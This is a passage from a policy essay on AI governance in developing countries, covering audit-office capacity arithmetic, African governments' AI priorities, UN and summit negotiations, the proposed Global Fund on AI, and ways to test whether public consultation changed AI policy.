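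The EU act relies on standards organisations, accredited testing bodies, national authorities with technical staff, and courts that can overrule those authorities. A country that copies the act's articles doesn't get any of these. Ethiopia's bill would make the Ethiopian AI Institute the regulator, but the institute already has a mandate to develop and sell AI products, so it would be supervising its own competitors. The bill also includes criminal penalties. Where there are few inspectors, most offenders will escape, and the authorities can choose whom to prosecute.

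Copying European rules can still be sensible. An exporter in Nairobi who already meets them doesn't have to learn a second set, and regulators can use European guidance and court decisions. Writing a law from scratch doesn't guarantee a good fit. Okolo and Raji describe a 2023 Kenyan bill that would require licences for work in AI and robotics, and critics doubted that anyone could enforce it effectively. A Nigerian bill requires risk assessment but doesn't sort systems by risk, so a regulator would have no guidance on where to look first.

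A government can also make a copied law harder to administer than the original. Under the EU act, developers assess most high-risk systems themselves, and authorities step in when something looks wrong. If a ministry copies the EU's list of high-risk uses but requires a state audit of every system on it, it commits to more inspection than the EU does and has fewer inspectors to do the work. Only 26.8% of the African states measured in a 2024 index showed any concrete activity on AI safety, so few of them will have trained auditors.

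### An invented audit office

Suppose a country has 400 high-risk AI systems and its new law requires an audit of each. An audit takes one auditor 15 working days, so a round of audits takes 400 × 15 = 6,000 days. The audit office has 12 auditors who each work 200 days a year, or 2,400 days in total. A round would take them 2.5 years, and developers may have replaced many of the systems by then. The office would need 30 auditors to finish in a year.

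If the government can't hire 18 more people, it has three other options.

The office could audit fewer systems. It has time for 160 a year, so it could pick the riskiest, such as those used in hospitals and courts, and let the other 240 file their own assessments. But somebody would have to rank the systems before auditing them, and a harmful one may look harmless on paper. The office could instead audit the top 120 and use the remaining 600 days for surprise audits of 40 of the other 280, which would give each of those a one in seven chance of an audit in any year.

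The office could **accept foreign audits**. If 250 of the systems come from abroad and have already passed an audit there, the office could spend four days on each, checking only what a foreign auditor would miss, such as answers in local languages or behaviour when the connection fails. That takes 1,000 days. The 150 local systems still need 15 days each, or 2,250 days, so the total is 3,250 days and the round takes about 16 months. If the checks on foreign systems took eight days each instead of four, the round would take 21 months.

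Or it could **join a regional pool**. Imagine five countries with the same number of systems and auditors. Pooling saves time on the systems that all five use. If they all use the same 250 foreign systems, the pool can audit each one once, which takes 3,750 days, or 750 per country. Each country then does its own four-day checks and audits its 150 local systems. Without shared systems, merging the offices would save no time, since five times as many auditors would face five times as many audits.

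| Approach | Days needed per country | Length of one round |
|---|---|---|
| Audit everything | 6,000 | 30 months |
| Audit the riskiest 160 | 2,400 | 12 months |
| Accept foreign audits of 250 systems | 3,250 | 16 months |
| Share audits of those 250 across five countries | 4,000 | 20 months |

The pool takes 750 days longer per country than accepting foreign audits, but the region decides what the main audit looks for and doesn't depend on a foreign auditor's access or goodwill. The pool also needs a treaty or contract that lets an auditor from one country examine a system used in another, and a rule for deciding whose systems to audit first.

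All these figures are optimistic because they assume that auditors spend all their time on audits. If complaints and court cases took up a quarter of their time, the full round would take 3 years and 4 months. A government could do this arithmetic in an afternoon before publishing a draft, and people responding to the consultation could ask to see it. A hospital association that learns there is time for only 160 audits can argue about which 160 to do, which is more useful than asking for "strong oversight".

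### What African governments give priority to

A capacity test shows which duties a state can carry out, but not which risks it should use its capacity to address. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, studied what African governments say they care about by reading 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten countries and the African Union (AU) between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the AU, and rated how prominent development and safety were in each.

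All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on economic development. Nigeria's links AI to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's presents the country as a hub for the continent. Attention to safety varied much more:

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

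A government's public statements can differ from its strategy. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium-high on safety, but its public statements rated low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that Ethiopians' "slumber" worries him more than AI does.

Iluobe and Selvan divide safety risks into proximate and structural. Proximate risks come from systems already in use and include disinformation, biased algorithms, privacy violations and cybercrime. Structural risks are longer-term and include AI concentrating power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Where governments discussed safety, they focused almost entirely on proximate risks.

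The finding that development dominates is convincing because it holds across nearly every document and in countries with very different incomes and political systems. The near-absence of structural risks is less clear. Kenya's strategy discusses the power of platforms and "data colonialism", which closely resemble concentration of power and dependence on foreigners, yet Iluobe and Selvan count them as near-term concerns. The AU's strategy has a line on "existential risks" and warns that foreign AI could undermine national sovereignty. A line or two hardly amounts to a policy, but Iluobe and Selvan overstate their case when they conclude that existing policies give structural risks no attention at all.

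The study has other limits. The two authors left out some statements because of language, and speeches about AI are often written for investors. They don't report how often separate readers would have given the same ratings. They also don't compare Africa with other regions, and they accept that it isn't unique in putting adoption first.

One possible explanation is that governments short of clinics and power stations see safety as a luxury that can wait. They reject this as incomplete because disinformation and surveillance already cause harm, and because large technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent. Their more practical explanation is that near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit the job of an existing regulator. For example, a privacy commissioner knows how to handle a data leak, but no ministry has a department that is responsible for the concentration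 of power.

### Following priorities or challenging them

An organiser who takes these statements as the region's wishes will consult about jobs, farming and investment, and will hear little about anything else. This approach is defensible, because elected governments have more right to set priorities than a foreign foundation or a safety researcher, and a consultation that keeps steering people towards distant risks can become another way of importing someone else's agenda. Staff time is also short, so an office with 2,400 audit days a year faces a real trade-off between innovation and safety, though Iluobe and Selvan call that trade-off largely artificial.

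A government's priorities may differ from its people's, and people can't ask about a risk that nobody has described to them. Some choices are also hard to reverse. A ministry that runs its tax system on one foreign company's model may be unable to afford to switch after ten years. Iluobe and Selvan cite this kind of lock-in to argue that governments shouldn't wait until they are richer to act.

The most reasonable course is for organisers to first ask people what worries them, without prompting, and then describe a few specific possibilities that hadn't come up and ask again. At a town meeting in Zambia, "What should happen if the company that runs the clinic's software doubles the price or shuts it off?" is a better question than "Should we prepare for structural risk?" Publishing both sets of answers would show how much the organisers' examples had changed people's opinions. Some of the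 resulting measures, such as a clause in every government contract that lets the ministry take its data and switch supplier, would take very little of a regulator's time.

However, people who want to challenge official priorities don't agree on the alternative. In October 2026 a Kenyan-led group, the Samawati Collective, launched the Africa Public Interest AI Council with a different complaint from Iluobe and Selvan's. The collective's director, Maurice Otieno, told Capital FM that meetings on AI strategy had plenty of expertise on infrastructure, investment and regulation but very little on what these meant for ordinary people. The council will look at democratic participation, culture and who shares in the gains, according to The Standard's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, which does not list advanced systems that escape human control among the council's topics.

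The council has six members, from journalism, AI governance, language technology, data infrastructure, open technology and digital finance. They will meet every three months for an initial two years, commission research, hold public discussions and advise governments and funders. They have no power to regulate, and no government has to reply to them. The public did not choose them, but the collective says they will be independent of funders, governments and companies and will publish their conclusions.

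They will be competing for attention with a better-connected body, Smart Africa's Africa AI Council, which dates from November 2025. Seven of its 15 members are government ministers, who can take its advice straight back to their own cabinets. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) lists eight independent members, including executives from Google, Microsoft, the telecoms company Orange and the AI firm InstaDeep. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Languages Hub is also an independent member, so not all of those seats are held by companies.

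The public-interest council's best opportunity is the AU's 2027 review, which falls within its two-year term. Its members could collect comments in languages that the AU's online form wouldn't cover and send the Commission a short list of proposed changes, each with an estimate of the staff it would need. The Commission could agree in advance to publish a written reply to each proposal, since African civil society didn't get a reply in 2024. Writing the replies would take an official a few weeks.

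## Taking part in summits and UN negotiations

The Global Digital Compact is a UN agreement on digital cooperation from September 2024. Its negotiation probably explains the rush over the African Union's strategy. The Compact led to a UN scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026. A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and reached New Delhi in February 2026. Most governments can now attend at least one of these meetings. Their influence there depends largely on how early they start work and whom they can send.

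### Where a small delegation can have influence

| Stage | What is at stake | What a small delegation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Which topics the meeting covers | A position ready months ahead, and someone to write it up |
| Drafting | The wording that everyone else must react to | A lawyer or technical adviser who can supply finished sentences |
| Choosing experts | Who summarises the evidence for governments | Qualified candidates, and officials with time to support them |
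| Negotiating | Which words survive | Staff who can stay until the end, clear instructions from home, and a bloc to speak with |
| Follow-up | Whether anyone acts on the text | Staff at home who can apply for funds, report progress and raise unmet demands again |

The early stages are the easiest to join, but a ministry that waits for its invitation to Geneva will miss them. The Dialogue's first co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, began consulting in January 2026 and proposed four themes that spring: AI's opportunities and wider effects, gaps between countries in access and skills, safety, and human rights. The Group of 77 and China, speaking for developing countries, gave its views on 13 January. Groups that couldn't travel could send written comments. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* recommends sending comments and lobbying one's own national delegation.

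Negotiating as a bloc lets a country with one overworked diplomat share the work with dozens of other countries, but the common position tends to leave out whatever its members disagree on. The Group of 77's statement in Geneva did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Uruguay spoke for the bloc, but in its own statement it called for AI grounded in international human rights law, as the EU and Australia did.

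In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (2026), Emrys Schoemaker of the United Nations University describes three shortages that stop states from using the seats they already have: some delegations can't follow a technical process, some ministries can't form a position, and some governments can't afford to send anyone. Nearly every country keeps diplomats in New York, so the person who has to travel is usually a specialist from the capital. If a ministry sends two specialists to four meetings a year, at $4,000 per person per meeting, it spends $32,000. That money might instead pay for a junior adviser at home, who could work on all five stages. A country that funds neither should probably hire the adviser first.

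Delegates with travel funding can still be refused visas. African representatives in Geneva complained that high visa refusal rates keep their experts out of global meetings, and some proposed an "AI passport", according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. The first Dialogue was in Switzerland and the second will be in the United States. A May 2026 policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, recommends holding the third in the Global South. It also asks organisers of future meetings to set aside money for developing countries to take part.

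The MAP-AI initiative helps mainly with preparation. Its organisers, a research centre at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, turned discussions with about 120 speakers into submissions to the UN. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the organisers also brought participants together with the Dialogue's co-chairs in Geneva immediately after the meeting. Online sessions and joint submissions let a group in Asunción contribute without a flight or a visa, but they don't get it into the room where governments agree on a text.

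### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026, the first in the series held in the Global South. More than 100 countries took part, and over half a million people attended in person, according to Indian government figures cited in the South Centre's brief. By the close, 88 countries had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and by March 92 had done so.

Each host has changed the subject, as Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* recounts.

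| Summit | Emphasis | Endorsed the main text | Main practical results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Safety | 29 governments | Britain's AI safety institute |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 10 countries and the EU, for the statement on safety science | The network of safety institutes |
| Paris, 2025 | Innovation and economic opportunity | 61 countries, without Britain or the United States | $400 million for public-interest AI, and a coalition on AI's environmental effects |
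| New Delhi, 2026 | Development and access | 88 countries | Voluntary platforms, and about $250 billion in investment pledges |

India organised its summit around seven themes, which it called chakras. One was "secure and trusted AI", and others included wider sharing of AI resources, economic growth, skills, and AI for science. Research ICT Africa, an African policy institute, welcomed the wider agenda because discussions of frontier risks often leave out harms that are already common in Africa, such as targeted hate and interference in elections. Safety researchers who fear that a crowded agenda draws attention away from severe risks would see the wider agenda as a loss.

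The declaration places no obligations on its signatories. They "take note" of a set of voluntary projects, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. The projects include a charter on affordable access to basic AI resources, a collection of AI uses that other countries could copy, and a Trusted AI Commons, which will gather safety tools, benchmarks and good practice.

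AI companies made a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to improve understanding of how people use AI in practice and to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures. The second promise is directly relevant to safety testing because the institutes' multilingual exercise had found weaker safeguards in several languages. But companies report their progress through a voluntary scheme, and a company could meet the promise by translating prompts and having an AI model judge the answers. A useful commitment would have named the languages and required native speakers to check the answers.

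The South Centre brief, co-written by someone who works in New Delhi, calls the Delhi summit inclusive and democratic and praises it for putting developing countries' concerns at the centre. Research ICT Africa judges the governance commitments minimal and "operationally thin". It points out that the declaration doesn't explain how countries without computing power or capital would get the AI it promises to democratise. It also notes that the summit produced no new coalition of governments, whereas the Paris summit did. These assessments are compatible, because the first is mostly about whose concerns people discussed and the second about what governments agreed to do.

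Visitors to panels and exhibition halls had no part in settling the declaration, so the attendance of half a million people doesn't refute Sequera Buzarquis' complaint that organisers shut civil society out of the negotiations. The number of signatories is also weak evidence of Southern influence. Research ICT Africa reports that 75% of them came from the Global South and 35% from the North, which adds up to 110%, so even the split between North and South is uncertain.

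India itself gained influence as host. It chose the themes and moved the series away from the agenda Britain had set. But that power passes to the next host, Switzerland, which will hold the 2027 summit in Geneva. Early signs suggest safety and security will be the main subject again.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN chose the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and an independent review, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release carried by EIN Presswire. The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

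At their first meeting, in March, the panel's members elected Maria Ressa of the Philippines and Yoshua Bengio of Canada as co-chairs. The UN describes the members as coming from every region, a description that would also fit a panel with 30 members from Europe and North America and a few from everywhere else. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so a Kenyan member doesn't represent Kenya. An official in Nairobi who wants the panel to cover mobile money fraud would do better to send its members good evidence than to rely on a Kenyan member.

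The panel's preliminary report, published a week before the Geneva Dialogue, already included evidence from poorer countries, such as the dangerous medical mistranslations in Tigrinya and the Kenyan studies of AI in clinics. This gives those countries influence, because the panel must present its findings at every Dialogue. But its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and most of that comes from rich countries and China. Even a regionally balanced panel couldn't report on how AI agents fail in Malawi's hospitals if nobody had studied it.

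The report's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab argue that the report is weaker on responsibility, because the panel acknowledged the concentration of AI development and the potential for government misuse but seldom identified who was causing the harm. The panel has since begun publishing briefs on particular themes, and its next annual report will come before the 2027 Dialogue.

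### The Geneva Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the panel in the same resolution in August 2025. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Reports of total attendance range from more than 3,000 people to more than 4,200. Far more countries took part than in the earlier initiatives, in which 118 countries had no part.

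The UN's press release says that developing countries "participate with full standing to shape outcomes — not as observers". The preparations give this claim some support. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions, over half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group.

Those submissions also give some reason to doubt that the North wants safety while the South wants development. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first. Since so many of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, many people there probably disagreed with their own governments' priorities. However, the UN's announcement doesn't break the rankings down by region, and a digital rights group may have used "safety" to mean protection from surveillance or discrimination rather than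 from loss of control over advanced models.

Critics accept that the meeting was open but question what it could do. Aneja and Gupta point out that the Dialogue has no legal authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They also object to its assumption that more access to AI is always desirable, and they found little discussion of AI in war or domestic surveillance. In a joint report summarised in CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked for help with visas, confirmation of speakers at least two weeks in advance, and a way to contribute when they couldn't get the floor.

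### What Southern groups asked for and what they got

The official outcome is an 18-page summary that the two co-chairs released on 8 September. They wrote it themselves after listening to everyone, so governments didn't bargain over its wording. The co-chairs saw four "areas of emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. Briefly, these are:

- AI could help development if countries build capacity as well as access.
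- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring existing efforts together.

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) sets out its demands in seven points. These can be compared with the five demands in the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), which two civil society coalitions published three days before the meeting. The coalitions are the Global South Alliance, with 26 organisations, and the Global Digital Justice Forum, with 45.

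| Demand | Who made it | Closest wording in the four areas |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to use AI, as well as access | South Centre | Build "capacity, not access alone" |
| Rules that work together without being uniform | South Centre | "Inclusive and interoperable approaches" |
| A global fund for AI | South Centre | Sustained investment is essential |
| A substantive role in setting safety and evaluation standards | South Centre | Gaps in capacity affect which countries can govern AI |
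| Publicly owned computing power | The two coalitions | Access to relevant technologies and resources |
| Heavier duties for those who gained most from the digital economy | The two coalitions | Stronger cooperation by everyone |
| An end to corporate impunity | The two coalitions | No company can govern AI alone |

The first two demands were kept almost unchanged. Neither costs any government money, and both leave countries free to regulate as they like. The others would require somebody to pay, give up control or accept a duty, and on these the co-chairs recorded agreement only on a general aim. The principle behind heavier duties, "common but differentiated responsibilities", comes from climate agreements. In May, the Global Digital Justice Forum had called for it in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) as the ground rule for international AI governance. The four areas do not distinguish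 one country's duties from another's.

Many delegations made the same point about capacity as the South Centre. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, said that the next divide would be over the capacity to shape technology. The similar wording therefore shows only that the co-chairs took up a widely shared Southern concern, not that the South Centre's statement caused the change.

### Following the Global Fund on AI

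In 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a fund to give every country a basic minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. Secretary-General António Guterres included the fund in a July 2025 report on voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity. In New Delhi in February 2026, he called for $3 billion for it.

Civil society groups then took up the proposed fund. Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) suggested that the Dialogue build on the fund, track the financing and draw up a roadmap for training and institutions in each country. MAP-AI's organisers, the Centre for Communication Governance and Global Network Initiative (2026), made much the same request in similar words. The groups share members, so their submissions count as closer to one request than two. In July, the South Centre asked governments in Geneva to establish the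 fund.

By September, the areas of convergence referred to "sustained investment" instead of the fund, with no amount, donor or date. The longer summary also records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. These calls don't oblige anyone to invest. Later that month, Schoemaker still described the fund as proposed.

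The $3 billion sum was modest. Divided equally among the 134 developing countries in the Group of 77, it comes to about $22 million each. The South Centre's brief gives a low estimate of $5 million to $6 million per megawatt for building a data centre in Asia and the Pacific, so each share would pay for about four megawatts and leave nothing for training or running costs. The whole fund would equal 1.2% of the investment pledged in New Delhi. Spending it on shared regional facilities and on people would therefore make more sense than building a small data centre in every country.

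This history fits the claim that the Global South has gained a voice but little authority. Southern groups could present the fund to every government but couldn't make any of them pay for it. However, UN experts and the Secretary-General had proposed the fund first, and it still lost its details despite their unusually powerful support. The Dialogue had no authority over anyone's budget, so the co-chairs' summary couldn't have created the fund even if France or Japan had asked for it in Geneva. But rich countries can finance their priorities without the Dialogue, and most of the fund's intended recipients can't.

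One case can't show what happens to every demand. A more promising test is coming, because the next co-chairs have to seek an agreed text, which will give governments something to bargain over.

### China, the United States and the middle powers

China aligns with the Group of 77 at the UN and also leads the 29-member World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The organisation promotes cooperation and doesn't make rules. A country that wants computing power or training soon may get more from it than from a UN fund that has no money.

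Schoemaker warns that bodies that choose their own members tend to offer computing power and standards on terms the recipient can't set, whoever leads them. That concern applies as much to American and European clubs as to the Shanghai body. Still, a founding member of the Shanghai body might shape its terms more easily than a country that joins later. Before signing, a government could ask who sets the budget, whether a member can leave without losing its data or services, and whether the body's standards favour Chinese suppliers.

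The United States didn't block the General Assembly's consensus resolution creating the panel and the Dialogue. But CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the country opposed UN governance of AI at a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch. Aneja and Gupta consider its absence from Geneva a serious weakness. Washington instead leads Pax Silica, a group that coordinates the materials and resources needed for AI computing.

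The argument that a small group can act faster also applies to the Dialogue. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes substantive agreement harder. But the American position disadvantages other countries, because conclusions reached without the United States are less likely to influence the companies that build most frontier models.

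Middle powers are trying to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing. Experts from Europe, Canada, and Latin America and the Caribbean held closed workshops before the Dialogue to find common ground on rights, standards and data, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing Transregional Partnerships in Challenging Times*. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the AI discussions at the 2026 G7 summit. These invitations let some Southern governments be heard by wealthy countries, but the host decides whom to invite and doesn't have to invite them again.

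For many smaller states, the UN is still the only place where nobody can exclude them. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, compares their approach to efforts to move international tax rules from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to the UN. Oweke (2026) explains in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that these countries found unfair systems hard to correct afterwards and want a say in AI's rules before they are set.

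### What the 2027 review could change

Governments will review the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Some accounts date the review to that month, while Oweke expects it between October 2027 and August 2028. It could alter the UN's role in AI in several ways:

- Governments could renew the panel and the Dialogue more or less as they are.
- They could give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, so that states agree on the text instead of leaving it to the co-chairs.
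- They could start talks on a treaty or another legal instrument on AI.
- They could decide that the new bodies don't work and end the UN's AI mandate.

A negotiated outcome would give small states more control over the text, since each could object to a sentence before agreeing to it. Governments that want no text at all could object too, and the result might be weaker than the co-chairs' summary. A treaty could bind the states that ratified it, but without the United States it would not cover most frontier developers.

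An earlier decision about the review's scope may matter just as much. The President of the General Assembly will appoint diplomats to run the review. Schoemaker argues that if they limit it to the Compact's paragraphs, it will be accurate but irrelevant to everything that has developed around the Compact. A wider review could compare the UN's work with the safety institutes' network, the G7's code and the Shanghai organisation, and let countries outside those groups comment on them. Schoemaker also proposes peer review, in which governments examine each other's records, as they already do on human rights. This wouldn't need a treaty, though small ministries would need staff to write the reports.

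On 16 October 2026, the General Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Unlike their predecessors, they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the review (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). Consensus may be hard to reach, because the first co-chairs noted that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance.

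Saint Kitts and Nevis has fewer than 60,000 people, and its ambassador will help to organise the talks and steer the drafting. A chair has to stay neutral, however, so other small states will need to bring their own proposals. They could press for a sentence on the fund that names an amount, a date and the body that will hold the money. They would then learn which governments object. The co-chairs' summary of the first Dialogue didn't require any government to reveal its objections.

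## Checking whether participation changed the result

Attendance is the easiest part of participation to count. CADE reports that the UN's Geneva Dialogue drew over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. To find out whether any of them had influence, a reviewer has to ask four questions:

- Who took part?
- What did they ask for?
- What changed because of it?
- Did the changed proposal work better?

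A ministry can hear from 500 people without changing anything. It can also accept a popular request, such as an audit of every AI system, and end up with a law that its inspectors can't enforce.

Official records often show only who took part. In the preamble to its AI regulation, the Government of Peru (2025) notes that public bodies, companies, civil society groups and citizens commented on a draft, and that a second consultation ran from 25 November to 6 December 2024. To learn what a particular group wanted, a reader has to find that group's submission, such as Access Now and Hiperderecho's *Comentarios al Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley 31814* (2024).

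Chile's science ministry, MinCiencia, made the influence of its AI policy consultation easier to check by publishing the detailed results on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. About 86% of the 209 respondents were individuals, and the rest were organisations. But the ministry then merged their answers with discussions among officials and experts, so it is hard to trace a sentence in the final policy back to any particular contributor.

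### Four ways to look for influence

| Method | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare drafts with comments | Whether the text moved towards a request | Somebody else may have caused the change |
| Interview the drafters | Why they accepted or refused a request | Drafters forget, and like to appear open-minded |
| Compare consulted with unconsulted proposals | Whether the consulted ones tend to do better | They may also have had more money or better staff |
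| Assign consultation at random | Whether consultation caused the difference | It takes many similar proposals, and the result may not hold elsewhere |

Comparing public drafts takes few resources and doesn't require anyone's cooperation. Lexcomm Vietnam (2025), a law firm, compared the 29 September and 10 October drafts of Vietnam's AI law and found that the second dropped a clause requiring the government to set out the details of labelling AI-made content, including reasonable exemptions. The firm could raise this at a workshop in Hanoi on 15 October. The drafts alone don't show who wanted the clause removed.

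Colombia's AI policy shows how many people could have caused a change between drafts. The cover of the August 2024 draft, Departamento Nacional de Planeación's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), names three government bodies and "other entities". The approved version of February 2025, CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), names eight, including the ministries of defence and labour. If a passage on jobs changed between the two, a trade union might have persuaded the drafters, but so might the labour ministry.

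A reviewer can look for evidence of influence in requests that are too specific to match the final text by coincidence. If only one group mentions a deadline, and the final text sets the 45-day deadline it asked for, the group's request is probably the reason. Official replies to each comment also help. Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security (Bộ Công an) compiled comments on a draft decree on data products and services, along with its responses, in *Bản tổng hợp, giải trình, tiếp thu ý kiến dự thảo*.

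Participants may have influenced a text even if their comments didn't change it. Officials who expect objections from hospitals may drop a clause before anyone outside sees it. Interviews can uncover this, particularly if the interviewer asks drafters, before showing them the comments, which passages they would have written differently without the consultation. Interviewing drafters separately makes it harder for them to agree on a flattering account. For a similar reason, Adan and colleagues plan interviews about Kenya's role in the joint testing exercises.

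Participants can also be interviewed, though they know more about how officials treated them than about why a text changed. Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group, collected the views of people who had followed the consultation on the country's AI strategy. It concluded that decision-makers weren't using available consultation methods, which made it hard to take part except by sending written comments. Civil society groups had less than a working week to comment on a document that officials had spent more than seven months on. Such a short deadline tends to limit people to small corrections, so a reviewer who counts only the changes they requested will underestimate how much they wanted to change.

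Comparing proposals that went through consultation with those that did not is a better test of whether participation improves anything, but officials choose when to consult, which can bias the comparison. A well-funded ministry may consult more and also write better rules, which would make consultation look more useful than it is. If officials mostly consult on their hardest problems, consultation would look less useful than it is. Randomly assigning proposals to consultation addresses both biases.

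### Ten comments in Uruguay

In May 2019, Uruguay's government posted a draft strategy for AI in public administration and asked for comments. The consultation page, Equipo de Gobierno Abierto's *Inteligencia Artificial para el Gobierno Digital* (2019), has ten comments and the officials' replies.

| Officials' response | Comments | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted, on substance | 3 | People working behind AI systems; academics' role in training officials; who takes part in governance |
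| Adopted, as a correction | 2 | Cut-off text on pages 4 and 10 |
| Already covered | 1 | A national campaign to explain AI in the public sector |
| Deferred | 1 | Deadlines and named responsibilities for each objective |
| Explained, with no change mentioned | 1 | An unclear passage on proprietary software |
| No answer on substance | 2 | Two attached documents, one of them from the communications regulator |

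The officials say they adopted half of the comments. Excluding the two corrections, the figure is three out of eight, or 38%. They didn't describe any comment as partly adopted or refuse any outright, although their reply about proprietary software is close to a refusal with reasons. In it, they cite the country's free software law and say they will assess exceptions case by case.

These figures depend on how a reviewer counts, since each attached document counts here as one comment but may contain a dozen requests. The three substantive adoptions also rely on what officials reported. One came from DATA Uruguay, a civil society group, which had asked whether academics and civil society would have a place in the governance model, whether all the participants would be Uruguayan and what form the body might take. Officials replied only that they had added the contribution to the first point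 of Objective II, which could mean they added all of it or just one phrase. Comparing that point in the draft and the final strategy would show how much they added.

Judging by the timestamps, the ten comments may have come from only a few people. Seven arrived within 38 minutes on the evening of 23 May. DATA Uruguay signed five of those, and the other two, which were corrections, came just before, so the same person may well have written all seven. Every comment that officials adopted was among these seven, so adopting half of the ten might mean that officials liked most of what one careful reader wrote.

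That reader did make a useful point. Some systems that companies sell as AI rely on people behind the scenes, so strangers may be reading sensitive data. Officials say they added this point to Objective V. But they deferred the request for deadlines and named responsibilities, which would have done the most to help people hold the government to its strategy. They replied in September 2020, more than 15 months after the comment, that action plans would cover these points and that they were still working this out with the new authorities. Southern groups at the UN had much the same experience with requests that would have placed demands on governments.

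None of this shows whether the 2019 strategy worked better because of the changes. A reviewer could ask Uruguayan agencies whether they now check for hidden human workers before buying an AI system, and whether they started because of the strategy. The second question would be harder to answer now, because Uruguay has since adopted a wider strategy for the whole country, which OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2030* (2025) summarises. An agency that started checking may have been following the newer strategy.

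### Experiments on participation

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly chose which AI rules or safety tests would go through consultation. The closest work is *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), in which Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow, trained a model on the answers and compared it with one trained on principles written by the AI company Anthropic. The publicly guided model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. The study directly compares designs made with and without consultation, but it covers only one country's public and one developer, so it provides little evidence on whether, for example, a Kenyan regulator should consult nurses.

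Development economists have run larger experiments on participation in general. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) studied 49 villages in Indonesia that were receiving money for projects such as roads, water supplies and sanitation. The experiment randomly assigned villages either to have representatives choose the projects at a meeting, as usual, or to let all adults vote directly. Where there was a vote, about 80% of villagers took part, roughly 20 times the share that normally came to meetings.

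Villagers who could vote were much more satisfied, knew more about the project, expected more benefit from it and were more willing to contribute. But the vote had a far smaller effect on which projects the villages chose. There was some evidence that projects chosen by women were in poorer areas. Otherwise, the villages mostly chose the same projects that a meeting would have chosen. Olken concludes that direct participation can make a decision more legitimate even when it hardly changes the decision.

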